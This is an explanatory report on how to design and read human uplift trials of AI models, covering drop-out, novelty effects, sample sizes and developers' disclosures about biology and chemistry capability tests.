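Trials that need no laboratory have given more mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise in which 15 teams used either the web alone or the web and an AI model. The teams with AI did not do significantly better. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large improvement. In it, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight sets of test questions, with time limits of up to 13 hours. People with AI got about 17% right, compared with about 5% for people with only the internet.

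The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures) and is further from 1 than the ratio of the success rates. Active Site's result for growing cells would rise from 1.25 to 1.8 as an odds ratio.

The 57 people took part in two different studies. Ten, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English and film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single task, with or without AI.

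For those 47 people, the result comes from one encounter with the problem and the tools on offer, so any novelty effect would be at full strength. The ten are more interesting, because two months is long enough for excitement to fade and skill to grow. Alternating also spread both conditions evenly over the two months, so practice at answering biology questions should affect them equally. But Zhang and colleagues describe how scores changed over the hours of a task, not over the weeks of the study. Within tasks, people with AI usually improved over time, while the scores of people without it stayed about the same. This shows that long sessions with AI can be worthwhile, but not whether later sessions help more than earlier ones.

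Alternating also has a drawback, because what people learn from AI and any loss of effort can carry over into the tasks they do without it.

Effort is a particular concern because most of the people answering written questions were staff on hourly pay, with no reward for correct answers. The researchers argue that this gave them little reason to cheat by using AI, but it also gave them little reason to keep working on a hard question alone. The researchers acknowledge that an expectancy effect could also have influenced the results.

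Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the trial, but only 11% of participants, about six people, used it. The researchers found no significant effect on the results, but they were unlikely to detect one with so few users.

AI models often did better alone than with a novice, which is the best sign that practice might increase the benefit. On one set of molecular biology questions, models working alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. The novices could have roughly doubled their score by learning when to accept the model's answer. So at least for written questions, a study of inexperienced users may greatly understate how much the same AI could help someone who knew how far to trust it.

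The tasks in the computer and laboratory studies differ far more than the durations do, so the large gain from a few hours at a computer and the small one from eight weeks in a laboratory don't show that the benefit of AI fades. A participant at a computer can hand in whatever the AI writes, but one in a laboratory still has to carry out the physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

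### A ten-person pilot with second attempts

A small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States shows that results can depend heavily on when researchers stop counting. The trial, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Anyone who failed could try again.

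| Outcome | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed them within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the intended product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group was ahead by two people after one attempt and by one after two attempts. This resembles the warm-up task in the Active Site trial, where the control group closed most of the gap, but the numbers are far too small to establish a pattern. Even if AI made no difference, a first-attempt lead at least this large would occur about one time in four.

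Experts also helped people who got stuck, and gave them brief guidance before a second attempt. This kept some people going who might otherwise have given up, so the researchers could watch everyone try more of the task. But the control group got this help too, and it may have replaced some of what AI would have provided. The second-attempt results therefore compare AI plus an expert with the internet plus an expert, whereas an attacker working alone would have no expert.

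Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather studies record in detail where people go wrong and how they respond. In their own early sessions, for example, volunteers lost time using a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice because its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none.

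They are right that a success rate alone explains very little. Hong and colleagues recorded what participants asked the AI, which later allowed Rodriguez and colleagues to identify wrong advice as part of the problem. But because people differ, studies should use random assignment and larger groups rather than give up on comparison. Without the control group, the researchers would not have known that three in five people could get through the task without AI.

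They suggest choosing the sample size by estimating the chance that a real attacker would give up after a failure, then dividing one by that number to get the minimum size of the AI group. If a determined attacker would quit after only 1% of failures, the group should have at least 100 people. This arithmetic is hard to defend, since an attacker's persistence does not determine how often AI leads to success. Even if AI enabled one novice in 100 to succeed, a group of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no such person. But persistence does matter to how researchers should treat people who drop out, because a student who gives up after three failed attempts is a reasonable stand-in for a casual experimenter but a poor one for someone prepared to fail fifty times.

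## How should an uplift study be designed?

Researchers should first decide whether to measure people's first attempts with an AI tool, typical use after some months, or use by people who have trained with it. This choice largely determines how long the study runs, how much training it provides and what the control group does.

| Stage of use | Who might need the answer | When to measure | Training | Control group |
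|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | A developer worried about casual misuse just after a release | In the first session | None | Usual tools, on the same day |
| Typical use | An employer buying licences | After three to six months | Whatever the employer would really provide | Colleagues who work without AI for the same months |
| Trained use | A government worried about a determined attacker | Once people stop improving | As much as the attacker could get | People who practise for the same hours without AI |

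When a study tests trained use of AI, the control group should spend the same number of hours studying textbooks and videos, as an attacker without AI could. If the AI group spends 40 hours learning to do laboratory work with a chatbot and the control group gets no preparation, the study measures the effect of AI plus 40 hours of study.

For misuse studies, Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend starting from an explicit threat model, which describes the attacker, their motives and their resources. The threat model also helps researchers decide whether to test first use, as for an attacker with one free weekend, or trained use, as for an attacker with a year to prepare.

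One study can measure several stages of experience, but it should report them separately. An average over twelve weeks mixes beginners' results with those of experienced users, so it doesn't describe either group well.

### Practice, training and withdrawal

The simplest way to avoid measuring people's first use of an AI tool is to let them practise beforehand, but some will drop out during the practice period. If practice comes after random assignment and only the AI group has to do it, people who find the tool useless will drop out of that group alone. Giving the control group equally long practice sessions with its own tools reduces this problem.

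Alternatively, researchers can have everyone practise with the AI first, then randomly assign the people who remain. Drop-out during practice then can't unbalance the groups, but the results cover only people who were willing to keep using the tool. The half assigned to work without the AI also lose a tool they have just got used to, so some may quit or work less hard.

Training only the AI group creates a similar problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that nobody can then tell whether the AI or the training caused the gain. Active Site avoided this in its biology trial by giving both groups the same four-hour AI course, although this also taught AI skills to a control group that was not allowed to use AI.

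To find out how much training adds to the benefit of AI, researchers need four groups: trained and untrained people with AI, and trained and untrained people without it. They then compare AI's benefit among trained people with its benefit among untrained people. Each benefit is estimated from only half of the participants, and subtracting one from the other combines their errors, so the margin of error is twice that of a simple comparison between AI and no AI. Matching the precision of the simple comparison takes four times as many people.

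Repeated tests show whether the benefit is growing or fading, but people get better at a test by taking it, and each test gives them another chance to drop out. Long and colleagues list balancing frequent check-ins against the burden on participants as one of the main difficulties of long studies. A reasonable compromise is to hold only three or four tests, use different questions each time, and rely on automatic logs in between.

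Researchers can also take the AI away for a short time to see whether regular users have become worse at working without it. They should compare these users with people who never had the AI. A test given right after the AI is removed may mostly measure reduced effort, and some participants may refuse to take it.

### Assigning people, teams or tasks

A study that randomises tasks, as METR's did, needs far fewer participants than one that randomises people. If everyone does k tasks and AI helps everyone about equally, a study that randomises people needs

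1 + k × (variance between people / variance between tasks)

times as many participants for the same precision. With ten tasks each and equal variances, that is 11 times as many. A baseline test narrows the gap, because it lets researchers adjust for some of the differences between people.

When a study randomises tasks rather than people, every participant gains experience with AI, so there are no newcomers or permanent non-users to compare them with. Habits from one condition can also carry over into the other. For questions about months of use, randomising people is usually better.

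Randomising people rather than tasks would also have helped with one of METR's problems, since a developer who has AI for every task or for none has less reason to withhold particular tasks. METR considered this design but pointed out that more developers would refuse to enrol, because half of the participants would have to give up AI for the whole study.

Fixed tasks are another remedy for withheld work, and METR used one in its pilot comparing two AI models. They suit studies of first use and trained use, but are less suitable for studies of typical use, because part of the skill people acquire over several months is knowing which work to give to AI, and a fixed task leaves them no choice. As a compromise, researchers could have participants list all the work they expect to do in the next fortnight, and then draw tasks from the list at random. Participants could still leave a task off,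 but in an open-source project the researchers could check the list against the public record of open issues.

When colleagues share tips or templates, researchers may need to randomise whole teams. This reduces precision because teammates tend to have similar results. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates' results, the study needs 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many people.

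Teams also matter when people share a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to finished software. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. If a trial gives AI to half of the programmers in a team, and they submit more code than the team's reviewers can keep up with, the control group's code waits longer too. This makes AI look more useful than it would be if everyone had it.

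The firms in that study chose when to adopt AI, so those that adopted early may have differed from the rest. Employers could easily avoid this problem by drawing lots to decide which departments get the tool first, which makes a phased roll-out a randomised trial. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies often can't give a new tool to everybody at once, so studying a phased roll-out adds little to the cost. The main weakness of this design is that the control group disappears once the last department has the tool, so the company has to leave long enough gaps between departments.

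### Keeping people in the study

Someone who stops using the AI should not have to leave the study. The survey of software engineers included only current AI users, so it missed former users who could have reported that the benefit had gone. Researchers running a trial should tell participants at the start that they can stop using the tool and still take the later tests for full pay.

Both groups should receive the same payment for attending the tests, with a larger amount for the last one. Paying for correct answers encourages effort, but as Paskov and colleagues note, it also gives the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. However, the larger final payment may keep people in the study who have lost interest and do the minimum.

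METR's ideas for reducing refusals include shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay. More people may well agree to work without AI for two days than for two months, but a two-day experiment can't show whether a novelty effect fades. If higher pay alone persuades enough people, the study doesn't need to be shortened.

Researchers can test whether pay affects who joins a study by randomly varying how much they offer, as the Danish survey of chatbot users did. If METR had offered half of its developers the old rate and the other half the new one, it could have estimated how much of the refusal problem came from the pay cut. It could also have checked whether AI helped developers who would join only at the higher rate more than it helped others.

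Anything that might exclude a participant should happen before random assignment. This includes the baseline test, attention checks and perhaps a trial session, which lets people who can't keep to the schedule leave early. In the experiments on fractions, moving the screening before assignment made exclusions almost equal between the groups.

Researchers should also record how many people they invited, how many declined and why, and what the decliners expected from AI, if they are willing to say. If participants choose their own tasks, they can forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, including the tasks they withhold. METR had such forecasts for the submitted tasks, and TFD relied on them. Forecasts for the withheld tasks would have shown how different the developers thought those tasks were from the ones they submitted.

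An exit interview can show whether people left because they were stuck, bored or on holiday, but not how they would have scored. To estimate that, researchers can choose a random third of the leavers, offer them generous pay for one final test, and count each result three times. This is often better than sending reminders to all the leavers, which tends to bring back only the most willing.

Before anyone sees the results, researchers should state in the analysis plan which dropouts they will count as failures and which as missing data, how they will handle the missing data in the main estimate, and which bounds they will report. Otherwise they can choose, perhaps without realising it, the method that gives the answer they expected.

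### How long should the study run?

A longer study can detect whether a novelty effect fades and whether people get better at using AI, but each extra week gives participants another chance to leave. If 2% of the remaining participants leave every week, a study loses 22% of its original participants in 12 weeks and 41% in 26.

Contamination also becomes more likely. The people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and separate schedules for the two groups. They also suggested an amnesty at the end, when members of the control group can admit to using AI without penalty so that the researchers can exclude their data. The amnesty is a good idea, but excluding the data is risky because people who turned to AI when they were struggling would be removed from the control group only, just as if they had dropped out. It is safer to keep them in the main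 analysis and report the results without them as a check.

The model may also be out of date before the results appear. Developers launched four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running, according to an essay for METR by one of the trial's researchers. The trial cost $1.9 million, about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

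The essay therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for the models released in between. If a trial later shows that a model was more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards. The essay acknowledges that this works only for releases a company can reverse, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download.

It also suggests that adding another model to an existing trial is straightforward, because most of the costs are fixed. The extra cost may be manageable, but each comparison becomes less precise unless the trial also recruits more people. Active Site's trial was already too imprecise, and dividing its 153 participants into three groups instead of two would have widened the margin of error on each comparison by about 22%.

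The essay raises the possibility of a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear, for periods when governments need constant evidence. Such a trial could also help with novelty effects, although the essay does not propose it for that purpose. If some earlier recruits stayed on and switched to the new model, researchers could compare them with the newcomers on the same date.

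A study should keep the model unchanged throughout if its purpose is to help decide whether that particular model is safe to release, or to measure the effect of practice alone. This requires the developer's cooperation, and the safety filters, hidden instructions and connected tools must stay unchanged too.

If an employer is buying a subscription, researchers should test a model that changes, since the employer's staff will receive the updates too. They should then describe the result as the effect of having the service during those months. If a major update arrives partway through, the researchers can move a random half of the AI group to the new version and keep the rest on the old one, which separates the effect of the update from that of experience. If they can't control the model or when it is updated, they can at least send it the same prompts every week and record when the answers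 change.

### A 12-week protocol

Suppose an insurance company wants to know whether an AI assistant becomes more or less helpful to its claims handlers over three months. Researchers measure how many cases each person handles correctly in a two-hour test. Scores have a standard deviation of five cases.

1. Before assignment, 396 volunteers take a baseline test without AI and report their past use of it.
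2. The researchers randomly choose 132 of them as the early group, which gets a half-day course and the AI in week 1. The other 264 keep working without AI.
3. At the end of week 11, the researchers randomly divide the people who are still waiting. Half become the late group and get the same course and the AI for week 12. The rest are the control group.
4. Everyone takes a test at the end of weeks 1, 6 and 12, using the AI if their group has it at the time. A few days after the last test, everyone takes one more without AI.
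5. The control group then gets the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this out of fairness, and it also gives people a reason to stay.

Leaving aside the week 6 test, the average scores might look like this:

| Group | Week 1 | Week 12 | Final test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (AI from week 1) | 23 | 26 | 20 |
| Late (AI from week 12) | 20 | 25 | 21 |
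| Control (no AI) | 20 | 21 | 21 |

Comparing the early and late groups in week 12 isolates the effect of exposure time, because both groups use the same model in the same week. The difference is 26 - 25 = 1 case, which is the net effect of 11 more weeks of experience.

The early group's benefit from AI grows from three cases in week 1 to five in week 12. People who first use the AI in week 12 gain four cases, so half of that growth comes from something other than the users' own experience, such as a better model or tips from colleagues in the early group. Without the late group, the researchers might credit practice with all of the growth.

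In the final test, the early group scores one case lower than the control group, through either lost skill or reduced effort.

Waiting until week 11 to separate the late and control groups prevents earlier drop-out from unbalancing them, because until then their members work under identical conditions and cannot know which group they will join. Earlier drop-out can still unbalance the early and late groups, because only the early group works with AI during those weeks. The comparison between these two groups, which isolates exposure time, is therefore the most vulnerable to drop-out, so the researchers should concentrate their follow-up on people who leave before week 12.

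Contamination could also spoil this comparison. If many people in the late group have already secretly used AI for weeks, they are not really newcomers, and the measured effect of experience will be too small.

### How drop-out changes the sample size

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

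people who take the final test. A difference of two cases is 0.4 standard deviations, which requires 99 people per group. A difference of one case requires 393. If a share a of the participants will leave, the researchers must enrol n / (1 - a) people per group.

| Share who leave | Enrol per group to detect two cases | Enrol per group to detect one case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 393 |
| 16% (as in the Active Site trial) | 118 | 468 |
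| 25% (as in the public-sector trials) | 132 | 524 |
| 40% (as in the two-wave survey of engineers) | 165 | 655 |

The protocol allows for 25% drop-out. The study could reliably detect a difference of two cases between the early and late groups, but not the one-case difference in the example, which would have a margin of error of about ±1.4 cases. Reliably detecting a one-case difference would take 1,572 people across the three groups, about 14 times as many as in the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed.

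Adjusting for baseline test scores can considerably reduce the number of participants needed. If baseline scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores, the adjustment removes about half of the unexplained variance. In one case, detecting the effect then takes 201 finishers per group instead of 393, which means enrolling 268 per group if a quarter drop out.

Enrolling more people restores the precision lost to drop-out but does not reduce bias. Suppose a quarter of the early group leave because the AI never suited them, and they would have scored two cases lower than those who stay, while the people who leave the waiting group are typical. The early group's average is then too high by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 cases. This bias is half the effect the researchers are looking for, and it would be just as large with 10,000 participants. Following up the people who leave is much cheaper than enrolling more.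 About 99 of the 396 participants would leave, so offering $200 each to a random third of them would cost at most $6,600.

### What the published guidelines recommend

Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), a general guide for UK public bodies, recommends considering an experiment first and ruling it out only if it is not feasible or appropriate. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers both uplift studies and benchmarks, which are automated tests of AI models. Its advice is organised by stage, from design to documentation, and aims to improve internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Addressing drop-out and novelty effects falls within those aims, but the framework is much broader. The 33 recommendations in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* are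 more specific to randomised trials.

The 33 guidelines recommend that researchers identify and address novelty effects, but don't explain how. They also recommend checking whether results are sensitive to learning or to changes in the AI system. None of them calls for a minimum study length, a practice period or a later group of new users.

Paskov and colleagues collected nine remedies from practitioners, none of which mentions novelty by name. The closest, on AI literacy, includes screening people for skill, balancing the groups on past experience, offering introductory training and adjusting for skill in the analysis. The practitioners also recommended phased roll-outs, which could supply the newcomers needed to test for novelty effects, but Paskov and colleagues link these to recruitment and to interpreting results across models.

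The 33 guidelines are much better on drop-out. They recommend tracking it separately for each group while the study is running, deciding in advance what level would trigger a review, and interviewing people who withdraw. They also recommend treating uneven drop-out as a possible sign of harm. This makes drop-out a finding too, and an employer would want to know if people left the AI group because the tool exhausted them. The practitioners' remedies mention drop-out only as something to correct afterwards by reweighting the data, which works only if the researchers have recorded the right things about the people who left.

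Two of the guidelines need amending. The sample-size guideline makes no allowance for drop-out, so a team that followed it exactly would end up with too few people. The quality-control guideline allows researchers to exclude participants for poor performance and notes that AI can mask a participant's weak performance. It should add that researchers must therefore make these exclusions before assignment.

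The guidelines also recommend a stricter standard of evidence for new claims about AI, a P value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. This makes employers less likely to buy a useless tool because of a chance result, but it suits safety studies poorly, because missing a real effect is the more serious mistake there. With 99 finishers per group, the stricter threshold lowers the chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations from 80% to about 50%, and getting back to 80% takes 167 finishers per group. The guidelines, however, also recommend treating P values as a matter of degree, and a safety team should probably do that and ignore the threshold.

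Much of this advice is untested in AI studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that nobody has piloted its full set of guidelines or checked whether following them produces better research, although many of them have a long record in medicine and psychology. The practitioners' remedies come from experience rather than from comparisons between methods. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies.

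Randomly staggered starts have worked on websites with very large numbers of users, but no published uplift study appears to have used them to separate the effects of participants' growing experience from those of model updates. One practitioner suggests trying out a study on AI agents before recruiting people. This could reveal confusing instructions cheaply, but it can't predict drop-out, because people leave studies for reasons that don't apply to AI agents, such as going on holiday or resenting the loss of their chatbot.

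Researchers could test some of the advice in studies they are already running. For example, they could offer a completion bonus to a random half of each group and see whether more of those people take the final test.

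## How should a published uplift result be read?

A reader can start by restating the headline result as a complete claim that names the people studied, the AI they used and the comparison made. The reader can then work out whether the choice of participants, the timing and the drop-out probably raised or lowered the result. How much an error matters depends on the decision, because a mistake that does an employer little harm can be serious for a developer testing whether its model would help an attacker.

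### Restating the headline

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a one-sentence template for such claims. In slightly simpler words, it is:

A published uplift result is an estimate of how much being assigned a particular AI, rather than a particular alternative, changed a particular outcome. The estimate has a margin of error and applies to the people, task and period studied.

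Anything broader needs more evidence, and a claim that can't fit the template usually goes further than its study did.

METR's first trial, run mostly in February and March 2025, studied 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. They took 19% longer per task (between 2% and 39%) when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools than when they worked without generative AI. The headline "AI slows programmers down" leaves out the details readers need to judge whether the result applies to them.

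The template doesn't include how much practice people had with the AI or how many results are missing. The length of a study doesn't show how much practice people had, since someone who uses an assistant for ten minutes a week gets little more than four hours of use in six months. I would therefore add "after this many hours of use" and "with results from this many of the people assigned".

Restating a claim also shows whether it is about people at all. *Principles and Guidelines* found that organisations use "uplift" differently. RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute connects it with harmful use. OpenAI rarely used the word, and its 2024 system card for the o1 model used it for improvements from one model version to the next. Uplift in that last sense is measured without participants, so it can't show how much anyone benefited.

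### Which way does each fact push the number?

The table shows how common features of a study are likely to affect its estimate of how much an AI tool would help typical users after several months.

| What happened in the study | Likely effect on the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly AI enthusiasts joined | Too high | They may use the tool more than other people would |
| People refused to work without AI, or held tasks back | Too low | The study lost people and tasks with the most to gain |
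| Users had little practice | Too low | They had not yet learned where the tool helps |
| The tool was new and exciting | Too high | The extra effort fades |
| Weak performers left the AI group | Too high | The remaining AI users are stronger |
| Weak performers left the control group | Too low | The remaining controls are stronger |
| Some of the control group used AI | Too low | The two groups became more alike |
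| The control group lost heart without AI | Too high | The AI group faced a weaker comparison |

Some of these effects can bias the result in the opposite direction. People without AI may work harder to prove they don't need it, and those who refuse to give it up may overrate it. A study of first-time users usually involves both inexperience and novelty, so unless the researchers tested people more than once, the reader should leave open whether the resulting error overstates or understates the uplift.

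Counting the entries on each side doesn't help, because one can outweigh all the others. Suppose a firm invites 500 employees to a trial and 200 join. Half of those who join get an AI tool. 90 people in the AI group and 70 in the control group finish, and the finishers with AI produce 20% more than the finishers without it.

The uneven drop-out changes the result only a little if the people who left would have produced 10% less than the finishers in their own group. The true gain among the 200 would then be 22.5%.

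The 300 people who never joined could matter much more than those who dropped out, and drop-out figures don't include them. Assuming that everyone produces about the same amount without AI, the average gain across all 500 employees is 12% if AI would raise the output of those 300 by only 5%, and 33% if it would raise it by 40%.

It helps to track how many people remain at each stage of a study. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to define who counted as screened, enrolled, completed and analysed. If a paper reports only that 100 people were analysed, the reader can't tell whether the study began with 105 people or 300.

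Readers should also be careful with a single surprising result, even from a well-run study. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research on the social and behavioural sciences in which repeat studies typically found effects less than half as large as the originals. Small studies are especially prone to exaggerated results because those that happen to overestimate an effect are more likely to reach statistical significance and attract attention.

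### Use now and use in a few years

A trial measures how well people use a model now, but a decision about releasing it may depend more on how well they could use it in several years. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse these two questions, and wanted studies to make clear which one their results address.

How much a model helps people can change even if the model stays the same. Users improve with practice and can copy methods that others have worked out. Software developers build better tools around the model. A first-session result captures almost none of this, and a three-month study may capture only part of it.

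A model's performance without a human partner is one clue to how much room there is for improvement. In the trial of written biology questions, models often did better alone than with a novice. A small gap would suggest less room, although people with enough expertise can correct a model's mistakes and do better than it does alone.

The point of comparison can also change over time. Another interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which reference points shift so gradually that nobody notices a large overall change. For example, if each of five new models raises people's performance by 10% over the previous one, each gain looks modest, but together they raise performance by 61%.

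Anthropic tries to avoid this in its biological and chemical tests by measuring uplift against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. This fixed baseline is sensible but hard to recreate. A control group with only the internet may still see AI-written answers in its search results, and its members may have learned from chatbots before the study. Either would make the uplift since 2023 look too small.

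### Which mistake costs more?

An employer usually has more to fear from an overstated gain, but mainly because of what it might do in response.

At the software company that set out to double its output, Claude Code cost $856 per developer per month by April 2026. If a developer costs an employer $12,000 a month, the tool has to save about 7% of their time to pay for itself. If a trial finds a saving of 10% but the lasting saving is 4%, an employer that buys the tool loses about $376 per developer per month. An employer that declines it because a trial found 4% when the truth is 10% gives up nearly as much, about $344.

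The overstated gain costs an employer more if it signs a long contract or dismisses staff because of it. An employer that wrongly declines the tool can try again the following year. The precise gain hardly matters for a cheap tool, since a $30 monthly licence for the same developer pays for itself if it saves 24 minutes a month.

In a decision about misuse, understating AI's benefit is usually worse than overstating it, because an attacker can practise and try repeatedly. Suppose one attempt at a harmful task succeeds 2% of the time without AI and 5% of the time with it. In either case, repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success.

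| Attempts | At least one success without AI | At least one success with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 22 points |
| 20 | 33% | 64% | 31 points |
| 200 | 98% | 100% | 2 points |

A trial that gives everyone one attempt finds a difference of three points. That is hard to detect in a small sample, and readers can easily dismiss it even when the sample is large. For someone willing to try 20 times, the difference is ten times as large. It almost disappears for someone who would try 200 times, because that person would probably succeed without AI and would mainly save time by using it.

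The table treats every attempt as independent. In practice, people learn from failures, which raises their chances, and some lack the aptitude and would keep failing. The table still shows why a reader needs to know how many attempts a trial allowed and how many the attacker in question could make.

A finding of no significant uplift also needs careful reading. In the Active Site trial, the main result was compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate. Someone making a safety decision should look at the top of the interval as well as the middle. Even a precise result near zero covers only the route tested, and the interviewee who wanted studies to separate present from future use also pointed out that it doesn't rule out uplift on other routes to causing harm.

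### Trials can also exaggerate the danger

A trial can also overstate the true risk, because researchers often make the task easier than a real attack. They may ask for a written plan, supply a laboratory with the right equipment, or help participants who get stuck. Anthropic acknowledges that even a perfect written protocol would leave a large gap between planning and execution.

Researchers may also test a model without its safeguards. Anthropic's human trials generally used a "helpful-only" version, which the company had not trained to refuse harmful requests. This is reasonable for measuring what the model can do, but someone using the public version would first have to get past its safeguards.

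In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a document published with the models to describe their abilities and risks, Anthropic gives less weight to results from short-term use because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-specified tests. It also finds that getting the best scientific work from a model still takes considerable expertise in both science and AI.

This is compatible with the concern that short trials understate what people could do after practice, because practice can make users better while real conditions make the task harder. Anthropic doesn't put a number on its adjustment, so readers can't tell whether it is larger or smaller than any gain from practice.

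Whether a study's design feature is a flaw also depends on the question being asked. Pairing a biologist with an expert AI user exaggerates what the biologist could do alone. But it may be a good test of what a well-funded group could achieve, since such a group could recruit one.

Exaggerating the danger is harmful too. Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that restrict advanced biological research, though researchers with approved purposes could apply for broader access. If a developer overestimates the risk, such restrictions may delay useful medical work for no benefit. Understating the risk still seems worse when the possible harm is catastrophic, particularly if the developer can't withdraw the model. A reader should adjust for practice and for artificial help separately, rather than pick whichever correction supports more caution.

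### What Anthropic discloses about its own trials

Anthropic's 2026 system cards show how much of this information a developer may leave out. The table covers four uplift trials, two from the April card for Claude Mythos Preview and two from the June card.

| | Virus protocol, April | Biological scenario, April | Chemical agent, June | Biological scenario, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the new model | 12 | 10 | 7 | 15, in five teams |
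| People without AI | 6 | None reported | 3 | None reported |
| Time allowed | 16 hours over three days | Up to 16 hours | Not reported | Not reported |
| AI experience or training | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | One experienced AI user per team |
| Drop-out | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The protocol trial is the best documented. Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists with no weapons background to write a full laboratory procedure for producing a virus. Graders checked each procedure for 18 errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. People with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for ten people with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the group with only the internet.

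Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 errors as the threshold for a notable ability, and the model missed that threshold by a wide margin. Working alone, the model averaged 4.0 errors over five runs, about the same as the people using it. This gives little sign that clumsy use held the group back, although more experienced users might have caught more of the model's mistakes.

An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, about one fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier group had the same 16 hours but could spread them over four days instead of three. The extra day might have helped, the participants might have been more able, or the difference might have been due to chance. A difference of this size between such small groups is not good evidence that one model is more useful than the other.

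Anthropic doesn't report how it divided people between the groups or how many started the trial. If a thirteenth person with Mythos Preview had dropped out who would have made ten errors, the true average would have been 4.7 instead of 4.3. That would not have changed the conclusion about the threshold, but the same loss would matter more for a model with an average close to 1.8.

Losing even one participant could matter more in the chemical trial. Anthropic describes the uplift over the control group as significant but doesn't give the two groups' scores. If all seven chemists with AI outscored all three without it, a standard rank-based test would give a two-sided P value of about 0.017. If one control had dropped out and all seven still outscored the remaining two, the P value would be 0.056, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

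The report on this trial also doesn't state how much time participants had. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that it is often very difficult to tell from developers' reports whether people had a day or a week. Without this information, a reader can't judge how far practice could have improved the result.

### The exercise that carried the most weight

Anthropic used its trials, together with expert reviews and automated tests, to judge whether each model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not. The decision on Mythos 5 was much closer, and the strongest evidence that it might be able to replace them came from an exercise with no control group.

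In that exercise, six biologists each worked with an AI expert for 16 hours on a plan to protect crops from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three teams with one. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

If all six teams had been equally good, non-specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in five. Because every team had the model, the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, but nobody tested that, so the comparison in the claim template would be with an expert guess.

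Anthropic repeated the exercise with five biologists for its September 2026 *System Card* on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. This time the specialist teams scored slightly higher, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. If each biologist had a different partner, there were ten participants, and the card doesn't account for the tenth.

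The September card reports no uplift trial with a control group. Anthropic says it may omit such trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. It calls this model its most capable yet but found only modest gains in biology. Skipping a slow trial may be reasonable in that case, but a series of modest gains is how the "boiling frog" problem arises. Anthropic has since released two newer models, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

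### How this compares with the STREAM checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what developers should report about their chemical and biological tests. It draws on advice from 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its main checklist is for benchmarks, but several items apply equally well to human trials.

| STREAM item | Anthropic's April protocol trial | Anthropic's June chemical trial |
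|---|---|---|
| What result would show a dangerous ability? | An average below 1.8 errors | No cutoff reported |
| Who took part, and how did the developer recruit them? | Qualifications, but not recruitment | Qualifications, but not recruitment |
| How well did people perform? | Average errors | A verbal summary |
| How did the developer get people's best performance? | Time allowed, but not pay or training | Not reported |
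| Who graded the work, and how often did they agree? | Length of the scoring guide only | External experts, but not how often they agreed |

The April trial does reasonably well on this test, especially because it gives a clear cutoff. The June trial does badly, although it informed a harder decision.

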